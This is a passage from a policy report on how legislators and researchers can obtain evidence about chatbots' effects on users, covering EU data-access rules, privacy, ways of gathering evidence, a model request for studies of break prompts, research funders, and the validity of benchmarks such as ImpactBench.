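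There is a reasonable argument for wider access. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. In its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the Commission also claims powers to investigate related systems and lists effects on minors and on mental well-being among the risks that companies must address. Chat and search would also be hard to separate. As Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, ChatGPT determines automatically when to search the web. One conversation may therefore contain replies with and without search. If researchers received only the replies with search, they could not follow how the conversation developed.

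Article 40 may cover Grok because it is built into X, a designated platform. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Small companion apps fall below the user threshold, so researchers can't use Article 40 to study the type of product that did worst in simulated crises.

The procedure for non-public data opened in October 2025 and has so far been slow for every kind of service. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026 and were still assessing them. In mid-September, regulators had not yet approved any, according to Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, whose remarks are reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital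 Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Two weeks before Weller's remarks, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. AlgorithmWatch says only that it made a request, so it was probably still waiting.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's failed application for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened. About 80 working days later, they learned that they had failed five of seven criteria. For example, they had not justified the data and dates they wanted in enough detail, or shown that their security was good enough. They also failed to prove that they were researchers, although they worked full time at two Dutch universities, because their documents were not in an official language of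 the authority that made the decision.

Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had treated the application like a request for a research grant, but it is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They also think strict checks are right for such sensitive data. Still, two of the team had taken part in a pilot on implementing Article 40, and if they failed, a small psychology department probably would too.

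Several steps also follow approval, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide to the Irish procedure by the law firm Matheson. The regulator sends the company a formal request, which the company can challenge in court or ask to amend. The two sides may go to mediation, and they have to sign agreements before the company shares any data. A team that applied for ChatGPT data at the start of January 2027 and waited 80 working days would get a decision around the end of April, before any of these steps began.

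The quicker route is of little use here because it covers public data, and most chats are private. According to Bruns, applicants don't have to be based in the EU, which may be the most useful detail for American legislators. An American team could apply, but it would have to study risks to Europeans.

| Route | Coverage | Main bias | Privacy | Dependence on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Few people, sometimes over months | Grave harm; lawyers choose the quotations | Intimate details may become public | Low once a court orders disclosure |
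| WildChat | Many conversations, often with old models | People willing to make chats public | Anyone can read them | Low |
| Data donation | Usually small groups | People with strong experiences may donate more | Donors consent; people they mention don't | Low if users can download their chats |
| Simulated users | Unlimited, but no real people | Poor imitation; models may recognise the test | No risk to users | Researchers need access to the product |
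| Clio and similar reports | Huge numbers of real chats | Company chooses categories and results | Outsiders see only groups | Total |
| Partnerships | Potentially millions of users | Well-connected teams; pressure to be kind | Depends on the agreement | High |
| Compulsory access | Potentially all users of covered products | Small products left out | Vetting and security rules | Company can object, but doesn't decide |

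### Protecting researchers from legal action

Researchers who collect data without a company's permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw. A chatbot company could object in the same way to an extension that records conversations, even if every user had agreed to be recorded.

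In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their products in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. Bommasani's group also wants legal protection for outside researchers. A statute would be more dependable, because a company could withdraw its promise after an embarrassing study.

Legislators would have to define good faith carefully, or a data broker could claim the protection by calling itself a research institute. They could require approval by an ethics board, informed consent, secure storage and a private warning to the company about any dangerous fault before publication. The protection shouldn't cover a university that carelessly leaks people's chats. Even a well-written law would make only testing and data donation safer, because it would not oblige a company to open its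 records to researchers.

### The privacy objection

In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. When users pressed a button to share a chat, perhaps with one friend, the system created a web page that anyone could find. Some of the chats contained medical questions and personal details. No researcher caused this exposure, which supports the Center for Humane Technology's view that leaving the data solely with companies is risky too. But it also shows how much a leak from a research archive could reveal. Under European law, a researcher might argue that these shared chats count as public data, although many users never meant to publish them.

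Removing names is not enough to protect people. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with a number in place of each name. Reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches, because all of them carried the same number. Chatbot researchers want each user's conversations linked in the same way, since linked records are the most useful for studying gradual harm. These records are also the hardest to make anonymous, because of the linking and because chats usually reveal more than searches do.

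People may also change their behaviour if they think researchers will read their conversations. Someone with suicidal thoughts might say nothing or move to an app the law doesn't cover, which would be bad for that person and would distort the data. This is a strong argument for using Sentinel-style queries instead of copying transcripts, and for asking consent whenever researchers need to read the chats themselves. It is a weaker argument against publishing counts of large groups, as companies already do when it benefits them.

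### Records of minors' conversations

Minors are the hardest group to study, partly because companies often don't know which users are under 18. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 accounts registered to teenagers and 2 million registered to adults, but 5% of the adult accounts actually belong to minors. A query limited to registered teenagers would miss half the minors, and probably the half who take more risks, since they lied about their age to sign up.

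Better age checks would help researchers but could reduce users' privacy. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, tells online platforms not to rely on the DSA's child protection article alone to permanently store an age or age range from such checks. The advice is sensible for privacy, but a company that follows it may later be unable to tell which conversations involved children. A ban on minors makes the problem worse, because those who keep using the service have a reason to hide their age and the company has a reason not to look for them.

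Researchers who ask younger teenagers to donate their chat histories usually need a parent's permission, and a parent who gives it may expect to read the chats. A girl who has told a chatbot that she is gay, or that someone at home hits her, would be unlikely to take part. The study would then miss the teenagers whom a chatbot may help or harm most. Researchers could recruit through schools and promise that parents will never see the transcripts, but they would need to tell families in advance what happens if a child appears to be in danger. They would also have to check new donations quickly, since a chat history may show that a child plans to harm themselves or someone else within days.

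## How advocacy groups and legislators find evidence and ask researchers for it

Better records of chatbot use will take years to collect, so a legislator drafting a bill now has to rely on what researchers already know. Few legislators read the studies; staff, lobbyists, witnesses and advocacy groups read them and pass on the parts they think matter. How a legislator asks for evidence therefore affects which studies they receive and how soon.

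| Route | Who asks | Who answers | Usual time | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff interviews | Legislative researchers | Advocates, trade groups, academics | Months | A report with policy options |
| Hearings | A committee | Witnesses it invites | Days or weeks | Testimony on the public record |
| Calls for evidence | A committee or ministry | Anyone | Weeks for replies, months for a report | Written submissions, then recommendations |
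| Rapid reviews | A ministry or committee | A research team | Weeks to about six months | A summary of published studies |
| Published research questions | Government departments | Any interested researcher | No deadline | Sometimes a new study |
| Matching services | A go-between working with lawmakers | Researchers it has trained | Months | Fact sheets, briefings, comments on draft bills |
| Open requests | Advocacy groups, research networks | Whoever sees the request | Minutes for a reply, months to use it | Contacts and lists of what researchers need |
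| Public reports | Consumer and advocacy groups | Users and their families | Continuous | Individual cases and ideas for studies |

### Staff interviews, hearings and published questions

JCOTS thanks nine people from eight organisations for information and background in its report on Virginia's two chatbot bills, published some months after the 2026 session. Two are trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Entertainment Software Association. Others, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and Encode, campaign for stricter rules. The list also includes the Family Online Safety Institute, RESET Tech, Data & Society and New York University's technology policy centre. The list has a fair mix of interests but no clinicians' organisation. JCOTS recommends that legislators seek out young people before the next session.

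Legislative staff can quickly discover objections to a bill by interviewing people, but they tend to call those they already know. One interviewee in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policy, says, "We tend to go to our usual suspects." Another says that after California cut its legislative staff and closed the Assembly Office of Research during a budget crisis, "people who were subject matter experts were the lobbyists now."

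Advocacy groups often read research that legislators don't. In *Comparison of Research Framing Preferences and Information Use*, Morshed, Dodson and colleagues (2017) surveyed 77 American advocates and 265 state legislators who worked on cancer control. The advocates reported seeking and using information more often, although the legislators made more use of legislative research bureaus. A legislator may therefore first hear of a study from an advocate who wants them to vote a particular way.

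Testimony at a hearing goes on the record, where other legislatures can find it. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei testified at the House hearing on chatbots in November 2025, and JCOTS cites her testimony in its report for Virginia. Some evidence links scientific testimony to stronger laws. In *Evidence and argument in policymaking*, Apollonio and Bero (2009) studied how six states developed workplace smoking laws and found that the states whose witnesses discussed more scientific evidence passed more protective laws. But six states is a small sample, and a state with a strong public health lobby might both invite more scientists and pass stricter laws.

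A call for evidence lets people volunteer answers. A British parliamentary committee publishes its questions, usually allows several weeks for written replies, and then invites some of the respondents to speak. Other bodies can use these submissions too. JCOTS took its comparison between chatbots and dangerous toys from a submission that Orben's research group sent to Parliament. Researchers with time to write are more likely to reply, so a committee that wants to hear from a busy hospital psychiatrist may still have to contact one directly.

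A ministry can ask a team for a rapid review, which summarises the published studies faster than a full systematic review. The team might search fewer databases, or have one person instead of two decide which studies to include. This can cut the work from more than a year to a few months, at the risk of missing relevant studies. The risk is probably acceptable for chatbots, because a review that started 18 months ago and finished today would leave out most of the trials that now exist.

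Even a few months may be too long to wait for research. Policymakers interviewed for *Evaluating and Using Observational Evidence* said the different timescales of science and policy were a barrier to using good evidence. The study recommends that departments invite specialists in for a "scientific chat" about planned policies when new research would take too long. A specialist could point out an obvious mistake in a draft in an afternoon. But a chat leaves no evidence that outsiders can check, and the advice depends on which specialist the department invites.

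British government departments also publish lists of questions they want researchers to answer, called Areas of Research Interest. The lists help researchers choose useful topics before any bill exists. Listing a question doesn't by itself provide funding or set a deadline, so an answer may arrive after the minister has left the post. An American legislature could copy the idea cheaply. JCOTS, for example, could publish the questions it could not answer about its own recommendations, starting with whether break reminders every two hours make any difference.

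### The Research-to-Policy Collaboration

Pennsylvania State University's Research-to-Policy Collaboration tries to build lasting contact between lawmakers and researchers. It works in stages:

1. A trained policy associate meets a legislator's staff and asks about their goals and what evidence they need.
2. The programme recruits researchers with relevant expertise into a "rapid response network" and teaches them how legislatures work, including the rules on lobbying.
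3. It matches a small team of these researchers with the office and arranges a meeting.
4. The office asks for what it needs, such as a fact sheet, a briefing, testimony or comments on a draft bill.
5. If all goes well, the staff later call the same researchers with new questions.

Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the programme on the US Congress in 2019 (*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*). They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to the full programme or to a control group that received publicly available research materials. They randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to an ordinary training course on working with policymakers. All the work concerned children and families.

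In the six months after the programme began, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 mentioned research evidence. The share of offices that introduced at least one such bill was 23.3% higher in the programme group. Crowley and colleagues probably mean percentage points, because a relative difference of that size would not have been statistically significant with so few offices. If the groups were equal in size, about 77% of offices in the programme group introduced such a bill, compared with 54% in the other group. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 42 points.

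Staff in the programme group also rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but not more valuable for directly shaping policy or defending positions they already held. Researchers in the control group had less contact with policymakers as the trial went on, while those in the programme kept about the same level. The programme therefore seems to have prevented a decline in contact more than it increased contact.

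This is unusually good evidence for a method of informing lawmakers, since hardly anyone tests such methods. But the outcome was the wording of bills, and Crowley and colleagues counted a bill as using evidence if it referred to findings or merely called for a study. By that standard, the SAFE BOTs Act would count because it orders four years of research, regardless of whether evidence supports its break reminders. The trial doesn't show that the offices in the programme described research accurately or wrote better laws. The team that developed the programme also ran the trial, so a test by outsiders would be valuable.

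Crowley and Scott write in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that federal behavioural health bills citing scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. The citations may not be the reason, because senior members with large staffs may find it easier both to cite research and to pass bills.

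The same research centre has tried cheaper methods. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, tested a related approach in a randomised trial with state legislators and found mixed effects on how they used research in public. Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative's *Advancing relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four quick trials in which the centre emailed fact sheets to legislators and staff. The most reliable ways to get people to engage with the research were to put the legislator's name or district in the subject line and to choose recipients by committee, both of which an advocacy group could start doing immediately.

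In March 2026 the Evidence-to-Impact Collaborative published a brief on AI and young people's wellbeing. The options it suggests are age gates, simpler language for minors, and testing before release for higher-risk uses such as addiction counselling. It describes no study of how any of these affects chatbot users. A matching service can introduce a legislator to the right researcher within months, but the study the legislator needs may not have been done yet.

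### Humane Evals and its ten-minute form

The Center for Humane Technology began organising the people who could do such studies in 2026. Its Humane Evals programme supports the measurement of AI's effects on thought, emotions, relationships and society. Imran Khan leads the Center's work on the subject, according to *Why aren’t we measuring how AI affects humans*.

In its launch post, the Center for Humane Technology describes three obstacles: researchers disagree about what to measure, their tools are new and unvalidated, and they lack shared infrastructure, so most teams build their tests from scratch. Even a good test may examine the wrong thing, because researchers usually send messages directly to a model through a developer interface, while people use an app in which the company has added its own instructions and features. Character.AI offers researchers no such interface.

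The Center said it was assembling a small steering group of researchers and practitioners to map the field and decide where help would matter most, perhaps starting with access to data. It was also building a prototype evaluation to learn about the difficulties first-hand. It invited researchers, clinicians, companies' safety teams and software developers to get in touch.

In a later post, the Center for Humane Technology asks researchers to spend ten minutes on a form about the data they need. It plans to use the answers to design independent infrastructure for sharing research data. It wants AI companies to build a common system that researchers can query, and users to be able to donate their chats easily and privately. The answers would help with both plans, because the Center can't persuade companies to release data until it knows exactly what to ask for.

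The form is a sensible way to collect those needs. It takes little of a researcher's time, and a joint request from a hundred teams would be harder for a company to ignore than a hundred separate ones. But researchers use it to describe what they would like to study, not what they have found, so their answers won't help a legislator decide whether to vote to require a break prompt. The form also reaches mainly people who follow the Center or know someone who does. A researcher who thinks campaigners exaggerate the harms of chatbots may never see it, or may decide not to help.

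By early December 2026 the Center for Humane Technology had apparently not named the steering group's members or published the prototype or a summary of the answers. Its *Announcing the "Preserving What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI" Working Group* introduced a separate expert group, which planned a report on rights and protections for summer 2026. Humane Evals is new, so the lack of results is not a failure, but legislators who vote early in 2027 probably can't rely on it.

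The public replies to the Center's open request included three comments that could improve a study, at no cost to the Center. One reader commented that neither company data nor donated chats would capture what happens to children, and suggested working with schools. Another pointed out that neither source shows what happens after a conversation ends, and suggested working with doctors. Under the launch post, a third reader argued that concepts such as "dependency" come from English-speaking psychology and may miss harms in other languages.

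### Researchers who approach lawmakers first

Researchers sometimes write for policymakers without being asked. Jared Moore, Eric Lin and two colleagues wrote the Stanford brief for state and federal policymakers on therapy and emotional support, and put its five findings and nine recommendations on one page. They report, for instance, that chatbots don't reliably respond appropriately to people in crisis, and they recommend transferring such users to proper help. They also want to stop companies from presenting chatbots as licensed therapists and to give external auditors access to the models.

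A busy legislator can read the page in five minutes, and the researchers state that their chat records came from just 19 people. But some recommendations have much more support than others. The one on crises follows from a finding. The call for separate legal designations for therapeutic products and general-purpose models doesn't follow from any of the five findings, and none of them address whether a proposed remedy works. The researchers could show these differences without lengthening the page by marking each recommendation as tested, plausible or a matter of judgement.

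Some researchers and campaigners now set their priorities together. Psychologists and civil society leaders met at the University of North Carolina on October 19 and 20, 2026, and the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announced their shared agenda. Such an agenda can prevent ten teams from running the same small survey. Agreeing on questions is safer than agreeing on policies, because researchers who have endorsed a law may find it awkward to report that it doesn't work.

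A group from the MIT Media Lab and several other universities runs ImpactBench, a public platform for testing how AI models treat people. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that the platform launched in October and invites anyone to help decide what to measure. The MIT Media Lab offers to run benchmarks that other teams submit and send them the data. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports results from 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%.

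These results concern the models' replies, and no real users took part. The rankings also changed with the user's assumed age and the weight given to each measure, so a legislator who hears that one chatbot is "the safest" should ask which weighting was used. One of the group's criteria for a good benchmark is that later models should score higher than earlier ones. This is odd, because it would count against a benchmark that correctly found newer chatbots to be worse for people.

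ImpactBench also says that the MIT team's findings on companion chatbots "were cited as key inspiration" in California's SB 243. The text of the law doesn't confirm this, since it consists of definitions and duties and cites no research. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, about two months before the MIT team published its four-week trial of ChatGPT, so that trial can't have inspired the original version. It could have influenced later amendments, and the team's earlier work could have influenced the first draft. The citation may be in a committee analysis or a statement by Padilla, but ImpactBench doesn't identify one. Researchers who claim to have shaped a law should link to the document that cites their work.

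### Reports from users

Consumer Reports collects evidence from the public through a programme called Community Reports. It says that in an ideal project it works out the problem with the people affected, gathers data to test a hypothesis, and interprets the results with the participants. Anyone can suggest a subject by email. These reports could add to the "Bad if True" list of suspected harms, and the organisation could then study how serious each one is.

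If 30 parents report that a chatbot keeps messaging their children at night, Consumer Reports could ask several hundred families to record when the messages arrive. Those records would be far better evidence than the 30 complaints because they would include families who had noticed nothing.

In the last stage of a Community Reports project, the organisation campaigns for change with the participants. That is reasonable if the data confirm the problem, but otherwise the organisation has to disappoint people who gave their time because they were already convinced the problem existed. It could make this easier by telling participants at the start which result would end the project.

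### A model request about break prompts

None of these routes works well with a vague question. If a committee asks what research says about teenagers and chatbots, it will get surveys of how many teenagers use them. Suppose it is considering a bill like California's, which would require a break prompt for minors after three hours. It could send this request to universities, companies, advocacy groups and trade associations:

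> The committee wants to know whether a break prompt reduces the time that minors spend with chatbots.
>
> - Population: users aged 13 to 17 who had at least one session of three hours or longer in the past month. A session ends when the user has been away for 30 minutes.
> - Safeguard: a full-screen message after three hours that suggests a break. The user can dismiss it.
> - Comparison: the same chatbot without the message, with users randomly assigned to the two versions.
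> - Outcome: average minutes of chatbot use per day over the next four weeks, on all chatbots if possible. The committee also wants sleep and distress measured.
> - Deadline: March 1, 2027 for existing results, including any that count against the bill, and October 1, 2027 for new ones. The committee votes in January 2028.
> - Weakest acceptable design: a before-and-after comparison of usage records for minors in California, where the law has required such prompts since January 2026, and minors in states without that rule. Opinion surveys and simulated users can't answer this question.
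> - Result that would change the bill: the committee will delete the clause if the 95% range for the reduction in daily use rules out 15 minutes or more, or if the message clearly increases distress. Otherwise, the clause will stay if the whole range is above zero, and expire after two years if it isn't.

The choice of population matters more than it may seem. Suppose that daily use among these heavy users has a standard deviation of 90 minutes, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 15-minute reduction. The number of people they need in each group is

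$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 90^2}{15^2} \approx 565$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $d$ is the reduction. Now suppose that only 2% of teenage users ever reach three hours, and that the researchers recruit all kinds of teenagers instead. The other 98% would never see the message, so the average reduction would shrink from 15 minutes to 0.3. On otherwise identical assumptions, the trial would need about 1.4 million people per group.

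Heavy users are hard for outsiders to find. If 2% of teenage users are heavy users, a university would have to screen about 56,500 teenage users to recruit two groups of 565, and more if some dropped out. A company could find them in its own records, so the request should go to companies as well. Researchers could also show the message through a browser extension, as Zhao and colleagues did to block AI services, but this would miss teenagers who chat in a phone app.

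The California comparison is weaker, like any comparison between states. But a company that introduced the prompts only in California may already have the data and could answer by March, so the request could bring in useful evidence before anyone starts a new trial.

The committee has to choose the 15-minute threshold itself, rather than leave it to researchers, because the choice depends on how much annoyance and expense legislators will accept for a given benefit. It should do so before any results arrive, since afterwards each side will favour whichever threshold gives it the answer it wants.

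### When advocates collect only what helps them

*Mental Health v. Social Media* (Richards, Niitsu and Kenworthy, 2025) examined every citation in the pretrial filings of three prominent American lawsuits from 2023 against social media platforms. The filings relied heavily on sources other than research, and little of the research they cited documented a causal link between social media and harm to young people's health. They also contained little about differences between users, despite ample research on how effects vary among marginalised groups. Drawing on the same analysis, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski add that the filings cited outdated studies, used research on narrow samples and described health outcomes vaguely.

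Lawyers are supposed to argue for one side, and a defendant with good lawyers will answer them. A legislative committee can't count on hearing every side. Chatbot companies can afford to reply, but there may be nobody to speak for the lonely adults who benefit from a chatbot, or for the teenagers whom a weak safeguard wouldn't protect. Groups other than lawyers can also be one-sided. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski describe an analysis by Elson and colleagues, who found selective citation and overstated causal claims in professional organisations' policies on media effects.

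An advocate can mislead a committee by citing only the sound studies that support one side. Suppose 40 teams test a chatbot feature that has no effect. At the usual 5% threshold, about one team will find a significant harm by chance and about one will find a significant benefit. An advocacy group can accurately cite the harm and a trade group the benefit, while neither mentions the other 38 studies.

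The Center for Humane Technology faces this temptation because it both measures and campaigns. *What We Do* describes the Center's evaluation work as measuring how AI products affect people and also "shaping the public's understanding of these harms". An organisation that calls the effects "harms" before measuring them may find it hard to publish a reassuring result. In its favour, the Center's launch post also mentions AI's benefits and warns against confusing correlation with causation. The Center could reassure sceptics by including some of them in the steering group and promising to publish the prototype's results whatever they are.

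A committee can require everyone who submits evidence to include the strongest study against their own position and explain why it didn't change their mind. A group campaigning for limits on daily use would probably have to discuss Zhao's finding that the benefit of giving up AI did not depend on how much people had used it each day. A trade group that cites De Freitas on loneliness would have to discuss Ibrahim's experiments on flattery. If a group says no contrary study exists, the committee can ask that group's opponents whether they know of one.

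Publishing the search method would also help. JCOTS describes its method in three sentences, one of them a disclosure that it used generative AI for some notes and background research. It does not list the databases or search terms, so a reader can't tell whether it missed a study or chose to exclude it. One extra page would be enough for the search terms, the date of the search, the number of studies found and the reason for excluding any important study. If staff used an AI system to look for studies, they should also publish the instructions they gave it, because a request for "evidence that chatbots harm teenagers" will return mostly evidence of harm.

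Better still, the committee could have its own research bureau run the search and send the resulting list to all sides for additions. It should publish the replies and say who did not answer. Even then, a search can find only published work. If a company tested a break prompt, found that it had no effect and did not publish the result, the committee will learn of it only if the company volunteers the information or the law requires the company to disclose it.

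## Who pays for new studies, and whether the results can be trusted

However well a request is written, researchers need someone to pay for the study. Much of the money announced since late 2025 for research on chatbots and wellbeing comes from AI companies or from charities they help fund. Most of it pays for tests of how models reply, although legislators mainly want to know what happens to users.

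### The funders and their terms

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a $5 million programme to fund independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Grantees also get access to the company's models and technical support, and they must publish their work as open-source projects that any developer can use. Typical awards range from $500,000 to $1.5 million, according to *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (Vota, 2026), so the programme would fund between three and ten teams. Vota also reports that Anthropic will not veto or delay findings, and that grantees must disclose its funding in everything they publish.

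Anthropic is looking for evaluations that meet five criteria:

- They state clearly what they measure, including what counts as a pass or a fail.
- Clinicians and other subject experts help to design and validate them.
- They test for needless refusals as well as harmful replies.
- They reflect how people really use AI, which often means long conversations in which the risk grows.
- Their designers check the graders, which are often AI models, against real experts.

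Applications closed on September 21, and Anthropic promised that by October 5 it would notify the applicants it wanted full proposals from. By late November it had apparently announced no awards. Anthropic has set aside $200 million for outside research on AI and the economy, 40 times as much as for these grants.

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million in total. The call was open for less than three weeks and attracted more than 1,000 applications. A panel of OpenAI's own researchers and experts chose the winners, and the company did not name them when it closed the call in January 2026. OpenAI wanted datasets, evaluations and scoring rubrics, or insights that could inform its safety work, such as research on slang that its software might miss.

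Common Sense Media (2026) launched its Youth AI Safety Institute in May to test the AI products that children use, publish the results and set standards. Its named funders are Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and five people from finance, including the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones. The Institute has full control over what it publishes, and nobody who currently works for a funder may sit on its advisory board.

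The Institute also works with Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. According to the center's *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety*, a Common Sense Media fund supports research teams led by Harvard faculty, with a focus on evaluation and benchmarking. It is unclear whether any of the fund's money comes from AI companies.

Public agencies have much less to spend than the companies do. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares Meta's 2024 research and development budget of $43.8 billion with the $267 million that the US government spent on misinformation grants during the four years of the Biden administration. Most of Meta's budget presumably goes on building products, but even 1% of it would be $438 million in one year. Governments can still produce good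 research on users. Kirk's trial came largely from the UK's AI Security Institute, and several American bills would order new studies. Foundations also pay for some of the work that companies might avoid. For example, a Templeton charity and the Knight Foundation supported the paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues.

| Funder | Sum | Data or model access | Control over publication | What the money is for |
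|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5 million | Its models, with technical support | Grantees; no veto or delay | Open-source model evaluations |
| OpenAI | Up to $2 million | Unclear | Unclear | Datasets, evaluations, rubrics and insights for safety work |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Not announced | Its own test accounts | The Institute | Standards and product tests, with some research on young people |
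| Berkman Klein Center initiative | Not announced | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly evaluation methods and benchmarks |
| Public agencies | Varies | Usually none, unless a law or a company provides it | Usually the researchers | Varies; includes trials with users |
| Foundations | Varies | Usually none | Usually the researchers | Varies with the foundation's aims |

### Why the money buys tests of models

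Studies of people cost much more than tests of models. A year-long trial with 1,140 people in each group could detect a fall from 4% to 2% in the share of people with serious suicidal thoughts. Paying one group to stay off AI, at the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid, would cost about $2.4 million, excluding staff salaries. That is more than Anthropic's largest typical award and more than OpenAI's entire programme.

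The Center for Humane Technology describes three obstacles that also push researchers towards testing models: disagreement about what to measure, unvalidated tools and immature infrastructure. Researchers disagree partly because emotional dependence and delusions occur in people, so measuring them directly means following people over time. Researchers who can't afford that measure something in the chatbot's replies, such as flattery, and assume that it predicts harm. The Center says they are looking where it is easiest to look. Beth Goldberg, who directs the funding coalition Humanity AI, says on the MIT Media Lab's ImpactBench website that funders have also been working without shared measures of success.

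HumaneBench, released in 2025 by an organisation called Building Humane Technology, scores chatbots on whether their behaviour supports users' wellbeing, including whether they help people learn instead of just doing the work for them. ImpactBench has 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks, including 25 criteria from HumaneBench. ImpactBench scores whether a model shows desirable behaviours, such as encouraging healthy coping, and avoids undesirable ones, such as using pet names or claiming a unique understanding of the user. One AI system plays a teenager or an adult for six turns, and another grades the conversation.

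ImpactBench was checked more carefully than most AI benchmarks. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% of the developers had statistically tested the benchmark itself. For ImpactBench, 19 outside experts graded sample conversations, and the AI judge agreed with the majority of them in 83.3% of cases. But several experts graded the same conversations for only four criteria, all from HumaneBench. If the 83.3% figure comes from the nine conversations for each of those criteria, as seems likely, the judge agreed in 30 of 36 cases, and the true rate could be between about 68% and 92%. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion.

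Some scores probably reflect the test more than the models. For example, all ten models failed every test of whether they avoid intruding on a user's planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit those criteria before attributing the failures to the models.

Researchers have apparently not checked either benchmark's scores against effects on people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that ImpactBench measures "behavioral proxies", and that a model could pass a test of supporting independence without making its users more independent. Existing trials suggest that such proxies predict some outcomes but not others. ImpactBench counts flattery against a model, and Ibrahim's study found that flattery had a small negative social effect. Kirk's relationship-seeking chatbots would probably also score badly, but although they increased attachment, they had no measurable effect on mental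 health.

Researchers could test the proxies by randomly assigning several thousand people to models with high or low scores and following them for some months. If users of the models that scored worst on emotional dependence became no more dependent than the other participants, legislators should stop relying on that score.

Until someone does this, ImpactBench's "AI Nutrition Label" could easily mislead. A food label is useful because separate studies have shown what salt and sugar do to people, but there are few such studies of chatbot behaviour. The AI label gives one OpenAI model a B- and one Anthropic model a C+, based on overall scores of 0.71 and 0.69. The investor Vinod Khosla says on the project's website that legislators can't make intelligent choices without such a label.

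Better shared infrastructure would help researchers test finished apps, with their age settings, memory and crisis features, rather than models accessed through a developer interface. Robbie Torney, who leads the Youth AI Safety Institute's evaluations, says in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that the Institute's staff open accounts set to a particular age and hold the conversations themselves. A full assessment can take weeks, so the product may have changed by the time the results come out. Torney also accepts that a researcher with a test account is not the same as a teenager who uses the product in daily life. The Institute and the Berkman Klein Center hope to develop faster and better validated methods.

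Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* tells applicants not to use the developer interface to measure risks in a consumer chatbot. But according to Vota, the access grantees receive is to that interface, so a team that follows the advice may have to arrange its own access to the app. Anthropic also asks applicants to be honest about the limits of simulated users and to compare them with real use where possible, but it doesn't require anyone to measure what happens to users.

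### How company money can distort research

Companies can influence research without anyone behaving dishonestly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose methods already tend to produce results it likes. Suppose 20 honest teams study a chatbot that does cause harm. Ten run two-week trials, which have a 10% chance of detecting the harm, and ten follow users for a year, which has a 50% chance. If each team publishes one study, about 6 of the 20 studies will report harm. If a company pays the short-trial teams to publish three studies each, while the other teams still publish one, about 8 of 40 will. The share of studies that report harm falls from 30% to 20%, which would falsely reassure a legislator who counts studies.

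The best evidence that funding affects results comes from other industries. Studies paid for by drug and device makers report greater effectiveness than other studies do, and reviewers with soda industry money were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. For technology, Bak-Coleman and colleagues rely mostly on individual cases, many of them involving Meta:

- During a study of the 2020 US election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but they did not disclose these measures when they published the results.
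- Meta's researchers used a lenient test of significance in a study that found benefits to wellbeing. Teams working with Meta on possible political harms used a much stricter one. Under the stricter test, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform did not count as significant.
- In a project with the Center for Open Science, apparently the one that Przybylski disclosed, Meta gives four teams data on teenagers but won't let them request the specific posts that the teenagers saw. Its own researchers had found that teenagers with body image problems saw about three times as much content related to eating disorders as others did.

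These cases show how a company can shape a study, but not how often companies do. The different tests of significance may have an innocent explanation, because researchers who examine many outcomes are supposed to use stricter tests.

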